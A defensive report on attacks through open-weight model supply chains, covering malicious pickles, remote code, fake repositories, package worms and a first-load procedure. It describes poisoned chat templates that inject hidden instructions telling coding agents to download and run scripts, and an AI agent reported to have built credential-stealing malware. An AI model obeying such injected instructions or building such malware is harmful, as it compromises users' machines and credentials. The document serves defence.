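# Protecting open-weight models from attacks through developers' machines and accounts

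## How open-weight models are shipped and where attackers get in

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters, or weights, anyone may download. The weights are the numbers that training produces. Developers can run the model on their own hardware, train it further on their own data (fine-tuning) and publish the result. Much of this sharing happens on model hubs, which host model repositories much as GitHub hosts code. The largest, run by Hugging Face, has over 2 million models, according to its *Hub documentation*.

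The people who publish these models work on laptops and desktops that hold their passwords, signing keys and access tokens (secret strings that let a program act as a user on a hub, code host or cloud). An attacker who takes over one of these computers, or just one account, can publish files under a name that people already trust.

### From the training cluster to a company's server

Suppose a laboratory is releasing a language model with about 8 billion parameters. The repository would be roughly 30 gigabytes, based on the Llama-3.1-8B repository that Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) measured in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. The laboratory's training cluster writes snapshots of the weights to a cloud storage bucket. An engineer picks the final snapshot, converts it to a release format and uploads it to the hub. She needs a cloud key to read the bucket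 and a hub token with write permission to upload the files, and one workstation can easily hold both. The hub stores her upload as a revision, a fixed version with its own commit hash. Most users request the repository by name, though, and get the newest revision.

An outside developer then downloads the model to fine-tune it. He needs no credential unless the repository is private or access-restricted, in which case he needs a read token. He trains on his workstation or on a rented GPU machine, where he may leave a write token so that the job can save its results, and he uploads the new model under his own account. The laboratory has no part in this. Only a line of metadata naming the base model connects his files to the original, and as Meiklejohn and colleagues point out, nothing stops a publisher from lying in it.

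The next hand-over is usually to a third party who quantises the model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller hardware. Many people who run models locally download these quantised copies. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, the usual format for such copies. The 198 that contained a usable file came from 61 publishers, so a large share of local users depend on a few dozen accounts for their copies of the laboratories' models.

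The quantiser downloads the weights, runs a conversion program and uploads the output with a write token. None of the 198 repositories recorded the program's build environment, which can affect the exact bytes of the output. An outsider who repeats the conversion and gets different bytes therefore can't tell whether someone tampered with the file or just used a different compiler. Liu and Tsai did reproduce seven of eight files from four repositories exactly, by supplying details that the publisher had left off the model page. A laboratory's signature on its original weights can't verify the quantised file, which consists of different bytes and usually comes from a different person.

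The company that serves the model to its customers comes last. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) describes how this works in KServe, a widely deployed platform for running models on Kubernetes, a system that starts and stops containers across many machines. A platform engineer writes the model's address into a configuration file. When a new copy of the service starts, a helper program fetches the weights from a storage bucket or a hub, using whatever cloud key or read token the company gave it, and exits before the model server starts. The address specifies only the location of the weights, not their exact contents, and by default the helper does not verify the download.

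Kliukovkin concludes from the platform's design, not from a reported break-in, that a compromised bucket, a re-pointed hub revision and an intercepted download all lead to a server running unverified weights. His account also implies that a swapped file in the bucket spreads as the company scales up, without any employee deploying anything, because the helper downloads the files again for every new copy of the service.

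Google (2025) says a model should be verified when it is uploaded to a hub, when a company selects it for deployment, and when it is used as input to another training run. Models should also be verified when they are quantised, which Google does not list.

### What a repository contains

The weights take up nearly all the space in a model repository. The repository also contains a configuration file, which gives the model's architecture and dimensions, and tokenizer files, which map text to the numbers the model processes. A chat template turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives. Some repositories include Python files, typically because the standard software doesn't yet support the model's architecture.

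In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, the Python files run when the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. The chat template is also code, a small script that runs on every conversation. Loading software normally confines the script, so it shouldn't be able to access the rest of the machine, but it controls what the model reads and can add text that the user never typed.

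Configuration and tokenizer files are data, but a configuration file can direct the loading software to code elsewhere. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) cites earlier work on malicious configurations that trigger code during loading without changing the weight files. These small files also get less protection than the large weight files. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), people frequently edit or add templates and metadata after signing a model, so the signature does not cover those files.

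Some weight file formats hold only data, while others can run code when the file is loaded. Pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, can run code, and Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a program for rebuilding Python objects, and its instructions can import a function and call it with arguments that the file's author chose. If someone opens a malicious pickle with a loader that doesn't restrict these calls, the author's code runs with that user's permissions before the model produces any output.

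Hugging Face built safetensors to store model weights without the program that a pickle file contains. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file with a header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by raw numbers, with the header capped at 100 megabytes so that a malformed file can't exhaust the machine's memory. The project has become common infrastructure, and Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) announced its move to the foundation in April 2026. However, Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described the use of pickle in the major frameworks as pervasive.

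Safetensors guarantees only that opening the weight file won't run code. A Python file in the same repository can still run code, and the weights may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its author chose.

GGUF packs nearly everything needed to run a model into one file, with metadata that includes the tokenizer and chat template, followed by the quantised weights. Its common low-bit types divide the weights into small blocks, each storing a shared scale and a low-bit integer code for every weight. A weight is approximately scale × code, though some types add a minimum value per block. Like safetensors, the format has no place for Python code, but it does carry the chat template, so an attacker who replaces one file can change both the weights and the script that formats the model's input.

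### What attackers want

Some attackers use models only as a way to get code onto a developer's machine. The machine holds credentials for other systems, and if it has GPUs, time on them is worth money. Nguyen and colleagues describe an attack on YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, in which the intruders altered the code that downloads and loads models so that it ran crypto-mining malware first.

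Other attackers want to change what downstream users receive. They may replace the weights or tamper with other components. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) also lists tokenizers, adapters (small add-on weight files from fine-tuning), model code and software packages as possible targets for a supply-chain attacker. The attacker might spread malware to thousands of machines, or make a model inside someone's product misbehave when triggered.

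A third aim is to copy material the model's owner hasn't published, such as unreleased weights or private training data. There is less public evidence on this. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a record of an industry meeting on software supply chains, lists unauthorised access to models among the open problems participants raised. This shows that practitioners worry about it, but not how often it happens.

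Theft of the weights is close to the worst outcome for a company that sells access to a closed model, because the weights are the product. Once an open-weight model is released, though, a thief gains nothing by stealing the weights, because anyone can download them. Secrecy still matters before release, and indefinitely for training data and for models that the publisher never means to share.

Tampering becomes more valuable at that moment. A closed provider that discovers altered weights can replace them on its own servers. An open-weight publisher can delete the bad revision from the hub, but it can't remove the copies already on laptops, in storage buckets and in container images, or the fine-tunes that other people have built on it.

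### What a thief gets from one workstation

The table lists credentials that a model developer's machine commonly holds. What each one allows depends on the permissions the owner or organisation granted.

| Credential | What the owner uses it for | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Hub read token | Downloading private or access-restricted models | Copy the private models and datasets that the owner can read, including unreleased weights; change nothing |
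| Hub write token | Uploading models | Copy the same material, and also replace files or add revisions in the repositories that the owner can write to |
| Package-registry token | Publishing software packages | Release a malicious version of the owner's packages, which then runs on the machines that install it |
| Code-host session | Working on source code while logged in | Read private code, alter training or conversion scripts, and start automated build jobs that may hold further credentials |
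| Cloud key | Reaching storage and renting machines | Copy training data and snapshots, overwrite the weights that servers fetch, and run machines at the owner's expense |
| Signing key | Approving release files | Sign altered files so that they pass as the publisher's; a thief still needs another credential to put them in the official repository |

The two hub tokens grant very different levels of access. The software vendor StackOne says in its setup guide that a write token covers every repository its owner can write to. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a finding that some maintainers have access to hundreds of models. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes a narrower option, fine-grained tokens that reach only specified resources, such as a single model.

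Tokens also leak without any break-in. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite 2023 research that found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face tokens, and say attackers could use such tokens to make malicious uploads under other people's names. The count doesn't measure how many thieves used one.

### How derivatives spread a compromise

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a backdoor in them may survive into the new model. Fine-tuners also often copy the tokenizer, configuration and chat template unchanged. A malicious pickle file instead runs code on the fine-tuner's machine when he loads the base model. The copy he saves afterwards may be clean, but by then the attacker may have his write token, and so write access to every repository he maintains.

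Nguyen and colleagues searched public code, model metadata and Spaces (applications that Hugging Face hosts) for references to 16,977 Hugging Face models. Insights DB, a database of scan results from the security company Protect AI, listed all of these models as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in at least one GitHub repository, with 21,313 references across 5,040 repositories. They also found 1,239 Spaces that referred to a flagged model. In the recurring code patterns they extracted, they found no step that checked a model's origin or compared its hash.

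Fine-tuning seems to be a smaller channel for spreading unsafe models, and it is concentrated in a few base models. Only 136 of the flagged models (0.8%) had known fine-tuned children. They had 419 in all, 43 of which scanners had also flagged. Four base models account for 206 of the 419. One of the four, a sentiment classifier named `lxyuan/distilbert-student`, has 24 children with 11,925 total downloads, more than half of all downloads of the 419. The classifier also appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 Spaces, and five repositories ship container images that include it. A compromise of one popular base model can therefore spread widely, even though most unsafe models don't spread.

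These numbers measure exposure, not damage. A flagged model isn't necessarily malicious in use, and the most-referenced one is a test model from Hugging Face itself, which developers mostly load in automated tests. Only four of the classifier's 24 children had switched to safetensors, but a file in the older format doesn't necessarily contain code, though it can. The count of 43 flagged children is probably too low, because most of those 24 had never been scanned. Nguyen and colleagues also consider their totals a likely lower bound, since their search misses models that a program names in a configuration file or downloads from elsewhere.

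### The argument that models have a supply-chain problem

In a position paper at ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Meiklejohn and colleagues argued that attacks on ordinary software have counterparts for models. In their analogy, training data corresponds to a program's dependencies, training code to its source code, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the finished program. An attacker can slip a change into the training code, compromise something the code depends on, interfere with the training run, upload a modified model, break into the hub, or lure users to an imitation.

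They give cases for much of this list, though the cases vary in strength. Malware on Hugging Face is well documented (they cite a report of over a hundred instances), as are models falsely presented as the work of well-known organisations. Their only example of interference with a real training run comes from press reports that ByteDance dismissed an intern over it in 2024, and the intern was an insider, not someone using a stolen account. For compromise of a hub, they argue mostly from how easily a malicious insider could do it.

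Meiklejohn and colleagues also consider three objections: other problems with open models may be more urgent, the tools may be changing too fast to standardise anything yet, and protection may cost too much to be practical. They respond to the concern about timing by arguing that hubs can adopt the first measures without changes to every framework, and to the concern about cost by presenting a working tool for signing models. Neither response settles whether this problem deserves priority over others. Later figures from Nguyen and colleagues only partly settle that question, because they show wide exposure but don't count victims.

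In their position paper, Meiklejohn and colleagues think it difficult, "if not impossible", to prevent these attacks by technical means, because so many of them rely on old unsolved problems such as malware, or on finding a leaked token. After the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued web certificates, engineers built public logs in which a site's owner could spot a certificate they had never requested. Meiklejohn and colleagues want the same for models, so that a publisher can discover a release they never made. A log wouldn't stop a thief with a valid write token from uploading a file, but it would let the publisher notice if somebody is watching it.

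## Opening a downloaded model without infecting the workstation

Downloading a model is fairly safe, because files on a disk do nothing until a program opens them. The danger starts when a developer loads the model, follows the instructions on its page or chats with it. In the attacks that researchers reported on Hugging Face in 2025 and 2026, code ran in four ways: through a pickle file, through Python files that the loading library imported, through a setup script that the page told users to run, and through a chat template that made the model or a coding agent issue commands. Only the pickle route depends on the format of the weights, so switching to safetensors does not address the other three.

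### Pickle files

The main defence against a malicious pickle is a loader that restricts which functions the file can call. PyTorch's loading function does this through its `weights_only` setting, which is on by default from version 2.6. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the setting blocks the malicious pickles in one of the November attacks described below. Older installations remain exposed, as do scripts that switch the setting off to load an old file.

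An attacker can infect a workstation with one small file presented as a model. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository, found on 30 March 2026, that claimed to hold one of Alibaba's Qwen2 language models. It held no weights, only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file that opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. Anyone who looked at the file list could have seen that the file was too small to be a language model, but a script that loads models by name doesn't check the size.

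*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described a similar repository in May, with files presented as adapter weights. When Ali opened the files in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, surveyed the machine, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. They also collected environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts and often include access tokens.

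### Python files in the repository

The `auto_map` field in a model's configuration file names the Python classes that the model needs. If the user has turned on `trust_remote_code`, Transformers imports the files containing those classes, and importing a Python file executes it. This happens before the library reads any weights, so the attack works even if the repository's weights are in safetensors or the repository has no weights.

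The security company JFrog reported two attacks of this kind from a single account on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's summary of the report, a new account published `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, a credential stealer disguised as a fine-tune of one of Meta's Llama models. The code ran through `auto_map`, with copies in two pickle files. It collected environment variables, including those of the first process in a container, and any Kubernetes service-account token, the credential a container uses to communicate with the system that manages it. It then committed the data to the attacker's Hugging Face repository, using a write token built into the code.

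The stealer first took data from the machine where it was made. It ran in a test 14 seconds after the upload and posted data that included an OpenAI key, database credentials and a task list. From this, JFrog concluded with high confidence that ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, had built, uploaded and tested the model while running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

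Five hours later the same account, now under another name, published `mistral-7b-utterance`. It contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning about it. The hub disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day (nine were malformed tests). JFrog found no stolen data in the places set aside for it, so no victim is known apart from the agent itself. The damage was negligible, but one account could produce 13 repositories and a second, less conspicuous version of the attack within a day, which makes blocking particular names close to useless.

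### Setup scripts

Sometimes the attacker just asks the user to run the malware. On 7 May 2026 HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malware in a repository named `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The name imitated Privacy Filter, a model for finding and redacting personal information that OpenAI had released in late April (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says the page copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's PDF. The one difference was that it told users to clone the repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on other systems.

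The Python script displayed fake training output while it fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and secretly ran it. On Linux and macOS this step failed silently. On Windows it led to further downloads and finally an infostealer, which collected browser passwords and session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data, screenshots, and files from SSH, VPN and FTP programs. For a model developer, the cookies and SSH keys are probably the worst loss. A stolen session cookie can let a thief into an account without the password or second factor, and SSH keys often give access to code repositories and training servers.

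The hub's counter showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, enough to put the repository at the top of the trending list. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names that fit one of two machine-generated patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown. The operation also included six repositories that another account had uploaded on 24 April. They contained a nearly identical loader that fetched its commands from the same address, and five of the six had names indicating that they held GGUF files.

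Attackers have faked popularity elsewhere too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports on a later JFrog finding, from the end of November, in which attackers traded about 340,000 GitHub stars among their own repositories. They targeted people looking for Roblox cheats rather than models, but they used the same trick of persuading visitors to run a command.

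No loader setting or file format protects someone who runs the attacker's program by hand. (A setup script can also pull in poisoned packages, which are a problem of their own.)

### Chat templates

Loading software normally prevents a chat template from accessing the operating system. Attackers discovered in November 2026 used the template to influence the user, or an AI agent working for the user, into running commands for them, without trying to bypass this restriction. Düzgün (2026) reported the attacks in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, on the security site Malspark. A scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, and the models had 2,428 downloads in total by the following day. The "victims" in the title are downloads, and Düzgün notes that the number of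 people affected is equal or lower.

Three of the models, from an account named `timdedid`, targeted coding agents, programs that let a language model run commands on the user's computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), whenever a message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling the agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The inserted text never appeared in the chat. Nobody recovered the malware that the script would have installed, so its purpose is unknown.

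The other two models came from an account named `Mir2k`. Their templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. This attack is weaker than hijacking an agent because the command did nothing unless the user pasted it into a terminal, but people who use chatbots for technical help often paste commands.

Pillar Security had already demonstrated poisoned GGUF templates in 2025. TechIntelPro reports that the company informed Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, in June of that year. The attacks on the hub came about 17 months later.

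Some server software has also failed to confine templates. Cyber Security News describes a flaw, CVE-2026-5760, in SGLang, a program for serving language models. The part of SGLang that ranks documents by relevance processed templates with an unrestricted engine, so a malicious GGUF file could run code on the server without help from a user or an agent. The template in JFrog's first November model also attempted this kind of escape. Transformers' confined engine blocks it, but a server with an unrestricted engine would not.

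### The Mir2k files and what pinning would have done

Pinning means giving the download tool a full commit hash along with the repository's name, so that it fetches the same files every time. The `Mir2k` models are a good test of pinning because the attacker published them first and activated them later.

Both were "uncensored" models, which are supposed to refuse nothing, and each file had a Windows trojan appended to it. A GGUF file's header records where each tensor (a block of weights) starts and how long it is, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those ranges. Bytes after the last tensor therefore don't stop the model from loading or change its answers. The chat templates were still clean at the time of the upload, so nothing would start the trojan.

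Sources disagree on that first date. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告*, a summary of a Japanese news story, puts the first model on 14 November and the second two days later, while ThreatRoundup says the account created its repositories on 22 November. Both say that the attacker replaced both templates on 26 November, and that from then on the models prompted users to run the command that extracts the trojan from the model file and starts it. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the machine was idle.

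If a developer had adopted the first model on 25 November and pinned that day's revision, every later download on any of her machines would have included the clean template, and the model would never have printed the command. A colleague whose script downloaded the repository by name, without a revision, would have received the malicious version two days later. Someone who downloaded the file once by hand and never updated it was in the same position as the developer who pinned the revision. Pinning therefore matters mostly for systems that download repeatedly, such as build jobs and model servers that fetch their weights at every start.

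Her pinned copy would still have contained the trojan. 黃's Hong Kong news report, *免費本地AI藏致命木｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*, describes the early files as completely clean, but Düzgün found that they contained the payload from the start and lacked only the trigger. If she had first found the model on 27 November, her pin would have preserved the armed template.

Pinning helps even less in the other cases. No report mentions a clean earlier revision of the `timdedid` models, so there may be no safe version to pin. The privacy-filter script took its commands from an outside site, which a commit hash doesn't cover, so the attacker could change the malware without touching the repository. A model's pin also doesn't cover Python code that its configuration file points to in a different repository. That code needs its own pin, which Transformers provides through the `code_revision` setting.

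Removal took a few days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found all five repositories disabled on 29 November. By then the download count had reached 2,807, according to 黃, which was 379 more than when the warning appeared (some of these downloads were perhaps by other researchers). That day Ollama, a separate service for running models locally, still offered a copy of a `timdedid` model, listed with 173 downloads. Cornelißen recognised it without downloading it because its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint calculated from the file's contents, matched the one in Düzgün's analysis. Developers who keep a list of their model files' hashes can check them against published analyses in the same way, even if the files have been renamed.

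### What scanners catch and miss

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and shows the results on the repository's page. A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without executing them and looks for calls to dangerous functions. It can catch crude malware with almost no effort from the user. But the documented failures occur at quite different points in the scanning process, so a better list of dangerous functions would fix only some of them.

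In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Picklescan, Hugging Face's tool for scanning model files, had not flagged. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that the tool gave an error on the malformed files but missed the dangerous functions in them. Judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan's handling of such files. The fake Qwen2 model of March 2026 still stayed on the hub for three days, and when the people who found it checked, every scanner either showed "No issue" or had the file in its queue.

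A correct verdict doesn't necessarily prevent a download either. The adapter files that Ali analysed in May already had an unsafe label, but the public could still download them. A person who reads the page will see the label, but an automated job will probably fetch the files regardless.

The November attacks mostly fell outside what pickle scanners examine. A repository with only a configuration file and some Python has no pickle to scan, which is presumably why JFrog's second model drew no warning. ThreatRoundup says antivirus programs and pickle scanners raised no alert on the live files of the five GGUF models. Düzgün released gguf-radar to address this gap. It inspects the template and looks for hidden bytes without running anything, and it can rebuild the file without the extra bytes, leaving the weights unchanged. It also covers two other hiding places that Düzgün reproduced in the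 laboratory but didn't find in real malware.

These incidents can't be used to calculate a detection rate, because each involves a file that somebody eventually noticed, and the number that nobody has noticed is unknown. Measuring a scanner properly requires testing it on files already known to be malicious or harmless, which the November survey didn't do. In that survey, gguf-radar found five models of the kind its author was looking for, but this is little evidence of what it might have missed.

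The survey does show that such files are rare: it parsed 572,184 chat templates and found five malicious models. That rarity makes scanning difficult. A hypothetical scanner that caught all five but wrongly flagged one harmless template in a thousand would raise about 572 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct. Any scanner for rare malware has the same problem. A team that checks ten models a month can read every flagged template, but a hub with millions of repositories can't easily do so, which may be part of why hubs attach warnings to files and leave them available.

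### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors completely prevents pickle-based attacks, provided the loader uses the safetensors file. Repositories sometimes hold the same weights in both formats, so it is worth configuring the loader to accept only safetensors.

The format would also have prevented half of the `Mir2k` attack. Düzgün explains that the safetensors loader rejects a file whose declared tensors don't fill it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end as in GGUF. The other half, an instruction hidden in the chat template, would still have worked. Safetensors models have chat templates too, usually in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`, and instructions hidden there reach the model in the same way.

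Safetensors doesn't protect against Python code in the repository, setup scripts or backdoors. Attackers can also hide malware in the weights. Düzgün mentions EvilModel, a 2021 research project that wrote malware into the weights' least significant bits. A file altered this way is still a valid safetensors file, but the malware does nothing until another program extracts it.

People who run models locally may have to use GGUF, since llama.cpp and the programs built on it use that format. The places to check in a GGUF file are the chat template and the end of the file.

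### A procedure for the first load

The steps below start with the cheap ones, which stop most bad models before anybody has to build a sandbox.

1. Check the publisher. Follow a link from the laboratory's own website instead of searching the hub, and compare the account name letter by letter. Ignore downloads, likes and trending position. Then look at the file list: a language model without gigabytes of weights is a fake or a test, and a batch file has no business in a model repository. This takes a few minutes and would have exposed `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. The real cost is in the models one gives up. Most quantised copies come from third parties with no official link to follow, so a strict rule excludes a lot of honest work. The check also can't detect a thief who uploads from the publisher's own account.

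2. Pin the revision. Use the full commit hash, because a branch name can point to different files tomorrow, and record the hashes of the large files as well. Setting this up costs next to nothing. Maintaining it costs more, since fixes no longer arrive by themselves and someone has to look at the changes before moving the pin. With GGUF even a small correction to the template means downloading the whole file again. A publisher can also delete the repository, so a team that depends on a pinned model should keep its own copy.

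3. Refuse remote code. Leave `trust_remote_code` off, don't run scripts from the repository, and use PyTorch 2.6 or later with `weights_only` on. Of all the steps this one probably gives the most protection for the least work. Its price is that some models, often the newest, won't load until the standard library supports their architecture. A developer who can't wait has to read the Python files, pin them, and read them again at each update. That is a reasonable hour's work for a few hundred lines and an unrealistic demand for a large codebase.

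4. Scan, and read the template. Run a pickle scanner on anything that isn't safetensors or GGUF, and a tool like gguf-radar on GGUF files. Take the template from the downloaded file, because Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make the repository page display a clean one. Templates are short enough to read, and ordinary ones contain no web addresses or shell commands. For llama.cpp, ThreatRoundup suggests supplying a reviewed template through the `--chat-template-file` option and ignoring the embedded one, though a template that doesn't match the model's training can make its answers worse. The scans take minutes. They also produce false alarms, and a clean result tempts people to skip the last step.

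5. Load the model first in a container with no credentials and no network. Download the files outside, then make them available inside as read-only. Don't share the home directory with the container or pass it any tokens, and turn its network off entirely. Ask the model a few ordinary questions and read the complete answers, since the armed `Mir2k` models would have shown their command in the very first one.

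The container takes the most effort. Someone has to build it, get the GPU working inside it and install every package beforehand, and a program that expects to download something while running will fail. A team that tries new models weekly can do most of this work once and reuse the image. The effort may not seem worthwhile to someone who tries two models a year, and an old computer with no accounts on it gives much the same protection.

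Both restrictions matter. The stealer JFrog reported was written for containers and targeted their environment variables and service-account tokens, so running it in a container with the usual secrets would have exposed them. It also sent the data out through Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows only the hub would not have stopped it. ThreatRoundup recommends that servers that must reach the hub be able to download from it but not commit to it, which a filtering proxy can enforce.

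An uneventful first run is weak evidence that a model is safe. The privacy-filter infostealer looked for signs of a virtual machine or a debugger, and a template can wait for a phrase that the tester never types. A container also shares the core of its operating system with the host, so a flaw there could let malware out, and a full virtual machine separates the two better at some cost in speed and convenience. What the container reliably does is limit the loss if the earlier steps have missed something. (Anyone who has already run a suspicious file on a normal workstation has a different problem, and should assume that its credentials are gone.)

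The chat template still runs for every reply after the model leaves the container. If the model will drive a coding agent, the agent should ask for approval before each command or work on a machine with none of the developer's accounts on it. The separate machine is the better choice for long unattended jobs, because people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day will eventually approve a bad one.

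## Installing the software packages that model work depends on

Developers get most of the software they need to load a model from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a developer installs a package, the installer also fetches its dependencies (the other packages it needs) and their dependencies, so a single command can bring in code from dozens of strangers. All of that code can run with the developer's permissions.

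Most malicious packages on PyPI are new ones with misleading names, and careful reading gives some protection against them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), which covers two attacks in March 2026, describes a harder problem, in which attackers insert malware into packages already widely used. A developer can install the right package from the right account and still get malware if she installs it while it is compromised.

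Attackers compromise such a package through its release process or through a maintainer's computer. PyPI describes the second route as a cycle in which malware in one package steals tokens from the developers who install it, and some of those tokens let the attackers publish other packages.

### How Mini Shai-Hulud spread

Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), automates this cycle. A small wave hit packages from the software company SAP in April 2026. A much larger one began on 11 May with TanStack, a group of JavaScript libraries for web applications, after the attacker abused the project's build service. TanStack says nobody stole its npm tokens, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. Silva's *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, written for the security company Aikido, reports 373 malicious package versions under 169 npm names.

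The malware started during installation, before the developer had used the package. Silva explains that the altered TanStack packages listed an extra, optional dependency stored on GitHub instead of npm. When npm installs a dependency from GitHub, it runs certain setup scripts in it. One of these scripts launched the malware and then deliberately reported a failure. Because the dependency was optional, npm continued the installation, which looked mostly normal.

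Next the malware collected secrets. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) analyzes the malware for StepSecurity, the company credited with discovering the attack. The malware searched more than 100 file locations for cloud keys, SSH keys, saved Git passwords, registry tokens and the settings of AI coding tools. It also read the terminal command history, because developers often paste tokens into commands. On a build service it read the memory of the running job, which exposed even the secrets that the service masks in its logs. Kurmi's published examples don't include the file where Hugging Face's tools save a token, but the malware would still have collected any hub token in the command history.

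The worm then looked for an npm token that could publish without a second factor, and queried the registry for every package the token's owner maintained. It added itself to each package, raised the version number and published the new version. It then spread to anyone whose installer took the newest version, without a person choosing the targets. The first malicious TanStack releases appeared after 19:20 UTC on 11 May, and roughly three hours later the worm had reached the packages of Mistral, a French AI company with no particular connection to TanStack.

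Kurmi attributes the worm to a group known as TeamPCP. GitHub repositories apparently containing the worm's source code appeared the next day, according to Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud*, so other people are likely to copy it.

### LiteLLM and the stolen token

Seven weeks earlier, attackers had used a stolen token to reach a package much closer to everyday model work. LiteLLM lets a Python program use models from many providers through one interface. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), on 24 March an attacker uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI, apparently through a maintainer's account. The upload bypassed the project's normal release process, and the malicious code was never in the GitHub source, so users who inspected that source would not have found it.

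Version 1.82.7 carried the malware in LiteLLM's gateway server code. Version 1.82.8 also added a `.pth` file, which Python reads whenever it starts. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* notes that code in such a file runs without any import. A developer who installed this version would therefore have started the malware by running even an unrelated script in the same Python environment. The malware collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens, database passwords and environment variables, and sent them to a domain that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

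LiteLLM believes the attack began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that its build service ran. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and PyPI says this exposed the API token they used to publish. LiteLLM was more cautious about the connection while it was still investigating. Nobody seems to have tricked the maintainer, and neither account mentions malware on a maintainer's laptop. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy on 19 March to npm packages, tools from the security company Checkmarx, LiteLLM and, three days after that, another Python package called telnyx.

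The sources disagree about how long the LiteLLM releases were available. LiteLLM put it at about 40 minutes, and Dholakia and Jaff repeated that figure on the company's behalf in *Security Townhall Updates*. PyPI puts it at 2 hours 32 minutes, of which 1 hour 19 minutes passed before the first report. PyPI's figure is probably right, since PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine.

PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the two malicious versions in that time. LiteLLM normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes, so about 46% of installs took a malicious version. PyPI concludes that 40–50% of all LiteLLM installs had no fixed version and took the latest. Fewer than 119,000 people were affected, because build services install the same package repeatedly, but each of those builds may have had its own secrets. LiteLLM says its cloud service was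 safe, and that its official Docker image was safe because it uses fixed versions of its dependencies.

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, with isolated environments and stricter checks, but attackers got past these protections on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM (2026) reported that its own pipeline had built, signed and published a malicious version 1.107.0 to PyPI and as a container image. The official image, which had been safe to use in March, could therefore deliver the malware in October.

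### Axios and the fake meeting

Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. The attacker who took it over on 31 March 2026 had spent about two weeks targeting one person, its lead maintainer, Jason Saayman. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from the account Saayman published afterwards.

The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, copying the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a real Slack workspace with plausible channels and what he presumes were fake profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers. Then they scheduled a Microsoft Teams call, which several people seemed to attend. During the call, he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams, but it was a remote-access trojan, which lets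 an attacker control the machine.

The trojan gave the attackers Saayman's npm credentials. Adventures in Nodeland, a software blog, describes the attack as a takeover of the maintainer's logged-in session. A second factor at login does little against that, just as it does little against a stolen session cookie. Looking more closely at the invitation would not have helped Saayman, since most of what he could see was real or a good copy. He might have avoided the trojan by following a rule to install meeting software only through the program's own updater or the maker's website, and to join from a browser if that fails.

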